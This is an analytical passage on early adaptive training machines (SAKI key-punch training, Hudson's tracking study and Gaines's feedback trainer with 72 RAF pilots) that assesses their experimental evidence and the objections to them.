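The saving is harder to judge. If it applies to a course of four to six weeks, the other methods must have taken roughly six to twelve weeks, but Bird and Di Paolo don't describe those methods, the people who trained with them or how many hours they practised each day. Even a careful comparison with an ordinary typing class would not show that adaptation produced the saving, because SAKI also gave trainees a machine of their own, checked every keystroke immediately, set the pace and showed them where the keys were. A machine that did all this on a fixed schedule might have saved nearly as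 much time.

Beer, a complete novice, was reportedly punching eight keys a second (28,800 an hour) within 45 minutes, which is too fast to be typical. It is three to four times the expert rate of two to three keys a second. Bird and Di Paolo suggest that he was probably doing single-key exercises, but this explains little because the expert rate also counts key depressions, not whole characters. Eight keys a second leaves an eighth of a second for each key, less time than most people need to react to a light. Beer might have managed it in a short burst on a run of digits he already knew.

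Horwood also cites Romiszowski's conclusion that SAKI redesigned its exercises better than human tutors could, but he gives no results from a trial against tutors. Research on teaching machines in general was at an early stage. Two government-supported studies, at Sheffield and Aberdeen, were still unfinished when Kay and two other psychologists published their booklet in 1963. The three compared describing the machines then to describing the motor car after its first ten years.

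### Separating the sequence from the response

If people learn faster on an adaptive trainer than on the full task, the machine may have helped by responding to each learner, or it may have produced an easy-to-hard sequence that would have suited anybody.

Gaines planned an experiment on tracking skills to tell these explanations apart, with four groups:

- One group would start on the full task.
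- Another would get help that decreased at a slow, steady rate, however well or badly they did.
- A feedback group would get help that the machine adjusted to their performance.
- A yoked group would get the same sequences as the feedback group, with each person receiving the one that the machine had generated for somebody else.

The important comparison is the yoked one, in which two learners do the same tasks in the same order, but the machine adapts the tasks to only one of them. Any difference in how well they learn is therefore due to the adaptation and not to the sequence of tasks.

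On SAKI, a yoked trainee who had trouble with the 8 might get long time allowances and bright cues on the 3, because the course had been adapted to another trainee who had trouble with the 3. If yoked trainees learned as quickly as those whose course adapted to them, an employer could record one good course and play it to everyone on a much cheaper machine.

### Hudson's middle level

E. M. Hudson ran the largest experiment before Gaines's own, with support from the US Navy. Gaines reports in *Training the human adaptive controller* that Hudson trained more than 70 people for ten hours each on a difficult two-dimensional tracking task. The control determined how fast the marker's acceleration changed. Most people can learn to manage a car's steering wheel, which controls the car's sideways acceleration, but few can keep a system stable with one more step between the control and the movement.

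Hudson's automatic method of adjusting the difficulty failed, so he adjusted it by hand to keep each trainee's performance at a set level. He did this at two levels of difficulty and compared these trainees with others who practised the full task throughout. People learned fastest at a middle level of difficulty.

This result is good support for Pask's idea that a trainee learns best between boredom and discouragement. It is weaker support for adaptive machines, because a person made the adjustments and no group followed a graded course fixed in advance. Gaines's earlier paper reported "significant tendencies" in favour of the middle level, but he later wrote that the results showed this advantage "quite clearly".

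Other early work was less encouraging. In *Automated Feedback Trainers for Perceptual-Motor Skills* (1967), the final report on his research for the Ministry of Defence, Gaines noted that only Hudson had found any advantage in feedback training. R. Chernikoff's work in 1962 had suggested none. Gaines blamed the same fault that had defeated Hudson's automatic method, which set the difficulty directly from the trainee's error instead of adjusting it until the error reached a chosen level. If he was right, a trainer that responds to the learner in the wrong way can be useless.

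### Gaines's experiment with 72 pilots

Gaines tested his own trainer on 72 RAF pilots. Each sat in front of an oscilloscope and tried to keep a spot of light in the centre of the screen, using two buttons in the arms of the chair. One button moved the spot left and the other moved it right, but they swapped directions after every press. A pilot who pressed a button and saw the spot go the wrong way would naturally try the other one, which pushed it further the wrong way.

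A single number, D, set the difficulty from 0 to 1. As D rose, the spot swung about more before settling and an outside disturbance pushed it harder. For the feedback group, the machine changed D according to the rule

dD/dt = (3 − |E|) / 640,

where t is time in seconds and E is the spot's distance from the centre in volts. One volt was a quarter of an inch, and the spot could go no further than 9 volts. If a pilot kept the spot 1 volt from the centre on average, D rose by about 0.19 a minute. If the spot stayed at the edge, D fell by about 0.56 a minute. It settled when the average distance was 3 volts, or three-quarters of an inch.

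The other pilots trained at a constant difficulty, either high (D = 0.5) or low (D = 0.25). At the high level, the spot rushed from side to side under a beginner's control and stuck for a while at each edge. At the low level, it drifted slowly across the screen. Half the pilots in each group were told how the buttons alternated, while the rest had to work it out.

Everyone trained for two 20-minute periods. After each period, the machine switched to D = 0.5 without warning and measured the pilot's error for four minutes. Gaines then told the pilots he was going to test them, and gave them further tests at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.7.

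| Training | Pilots | Results without the explanation | Results with the explanation | Improved once they knew it was a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High difficulty | 16 | Almost no learning | Slight learning | 4 of 16 |
| Low difficulty | 24 | Little better than high difficulty | From very good to very poor | 12 of 24 |
| Feedback | 32 | About as good as low difficulty with the explanation | Best overall | 28 of 32 |

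Feedback training clearly beat practice at the high level. Pilots who started at that level hardly learned at all, though 23 of the 32 in the feedback group reached it during their 40 minutes of training. Gaines thought that a beginner's presses made the spot move so wildly that the pilot could not see what each press did. Feedback training kept the spot under enough control for the pilot to learn from its movements.

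The comparison with the low level is closer. Feedback training was far better for pilots who got no explanation, but its advantage was small and depended on the test for those who did. In his 1967 summary, Gaines wrote that the feedback group with the explanation did significantly better than all the others. In *The learning of perceptual-motor skills by men and machines* (1972), however, he reported that this group did not differ significantly from the pilots who had trained at the low level with the same explanation in the tests at D = 0.5 after the second training period. It did significantly better at D = 0.25, even though the other pilots had practised at that level.

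Gaines had also chosen the low level well. He had first tried the task on computer programs that learned by trial and error. The program most like his human trainees stopped learning at about D = 0.3, so he set the low level just below that. Even where the final results are equal, the feedback trainer has a practical advantage because it found a suitable level for each pilot during training, whereas someone designing a fixed course for a new skill would have to search for the right level much as Gaines did.

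The programs are weaker evidence for Gaines's suggestion that feedback training works for learners in general. Most of the versions he generated could not learn the task under any conditions, and he selected four that could. One of these learned well even at the high level, which no pilot did.

The experiment left out two of the groups that Gaines had planned, a yoked group and a group for whom the difficulty rose at a steady rate. It therefore shows that rising difficulty, adjusted to the trainee, can beat constant difficulty, but not how much of the benefit came from the adjustment. A fixed course that started easy and grew harder might have done as well.

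### Interest and interacting skills

The pilots' questionnaires do not support Pask's expectation that an adaptive machine would work partly by holding the trainee's interest. Interest varied little between the groups and was highest among those who trained at the constant low level with the explanation. These pilots also tended to rate the difficulty "just right". Forty minutes may be too short for boredom to matter, and RAF pilots are probably more motivated than most trainees. Still, feedback training must have worked in some other way here.

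Gaines's explanation was that the pilots had to learn two skills that interfered with each other. They needed to understand the buttons before they could learn how the spot moved, and they needed some control over the spot before they could learn the buttons. He expected feedback training to help most with such skills, and thought it less likely to help with tasks that had only one component, even a hard one, or whose components did not interact.

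Key punching only partly fits this description. A trainee who cannot find the 3 can still learn the 7, particularly if the machine allows extra time for the 3. The skills interact more when trainees punch letters, because they must remember a code and find two keys in quick succession. They also interact when trainees work fast, because hesitation over one key can spoil the next few. By Gaines's reasoning, SAKI should have helped more with letters and fast runs than with single digits. His experiment is not direct evidence for SAKI, though, because his trainer had one difficulty setting for the whole task and SAKI had one for each character.

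### After the training ends

Performance during training can be a poor guide to what a person has learned. A trainee with bright cue lights may punch quickly because the lights show which key to press. The problem is worse on a feedback trainer, which makes the task harder whenever the trainee improves, so the error stays about the same. Gaines therefore gave every group the same tests at fixed levels of difficulty.

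These tests also measured transfer, the use of a skill on a task that differs from the one practised. Among the pilots who got the explanation, those who had trained at D = 0.25 coped much better with the hardest test, at D = 0.7, than those who had trained at 0.5, even though 0.5 is closer to 0.7. The pilots who had trained at 0.5 had learned too little to transfer.

Gaines had no opportunity to retest the pilots, so nobody knows how long they kept the skill. The closest he came to a retention test was in an earlier trial, when one person came back to the trainer after some hours and immediately regained the level reached at the end of the previous session.

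Key-punch training succeeded if operators were fast and accurate at work weeks after the course, when they had no cue lights and no machine to set the pace. Bird and Di Paolo do not say whether SAKI's trainees reached 7,000 to 10,000 key depressions an hour on SAKI itself or on an ordinary punch, or whether they kept up that speed.

### Objections to adaptive trainers

Gaines warned that if a machine gives trainees extra information about their performance, they may rely on it to do the task and never learn to manage without it. SAKI faded its cues to reduce this risk, while Gaines preferred to add no new signals. His trainer steadied the spot so that pilots could see the effects of their own actions, then withdrew this support as they improved. Neither method guarantees independence, because both machines restored the help when performance fell. Nine of the 32 pilots in the feedback group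 never reached D = 0.5 during training.

Time limits may also cause anxious trainees to make mistakes on keys they know well. SAKI allowed more time after a mistake, but by then the trainee had already failed. A machine could instead let trainees switch the limits off until they felt ready. But key punching is done at speed, and some trainees would settle into a comfortable pace and stay there. A sensible compromise would be to remove the limits while trainees learn where the keys are and bring them back before the end of the course.

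The pilots' reactions to the announced test are slightly reassuring about how well feedback training holds up under pressure. Most of the feedback group did better once they knew that Gaines was testing them, while most of those trained at the high level did worse. Gaines had expected the announcement to cause stress, but he later suggested that the feedback group may have been able to try harder or benefited from the rest. People less used to tests might also have reacted differently.

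Another difficulty is that trainees may learn to satisfy the machine's criteria. Lake proposed that a machine should hide the weaknesses it has detected. This would make it harder for trainees to tailor their performance to the machine, and might spare them some embarrassment, but it would keep useful information from someone who wanted to practise a weak point. According to Horwood, the later software version of SAKI instead displayed messages such as "Difficulty with asdf". This seems the better choice for typing, because a trainee gains little by deceiving the program and can easily act on the message.

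Beer's remark that the trainee is "being conditioned" points to a more basic objection, that a person can learn to respond correctly without understanding anything. In touch-typing, employers want an automatic response. Gaines found that people who had mastered his push-buttons had lost their earlier ability to explain what they were doing and why, though this did them no harm.

Understanding matters more while the skill is still forming. The explanation of the buttons helped Gaines's pilots, and in the feedback group it helped more after the second training period than after the first. Many pilots told him they could not follow it until they had tried the task. A trainer that only adjusts difficulty cannot offer an explanation at the right moment. Horwood cites L. N. Landa's classification of teaching programs, which has a separate category for programs that diagnose why a learner answered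 wrongly, and he places SAKI in the category below it. Gaines proposed the simpler remedy of connecting his trainer to a machine that could show slides and play recorded speech. If the difficulty had not risen far enough after a certain time, the machine would explain the task again in different words.
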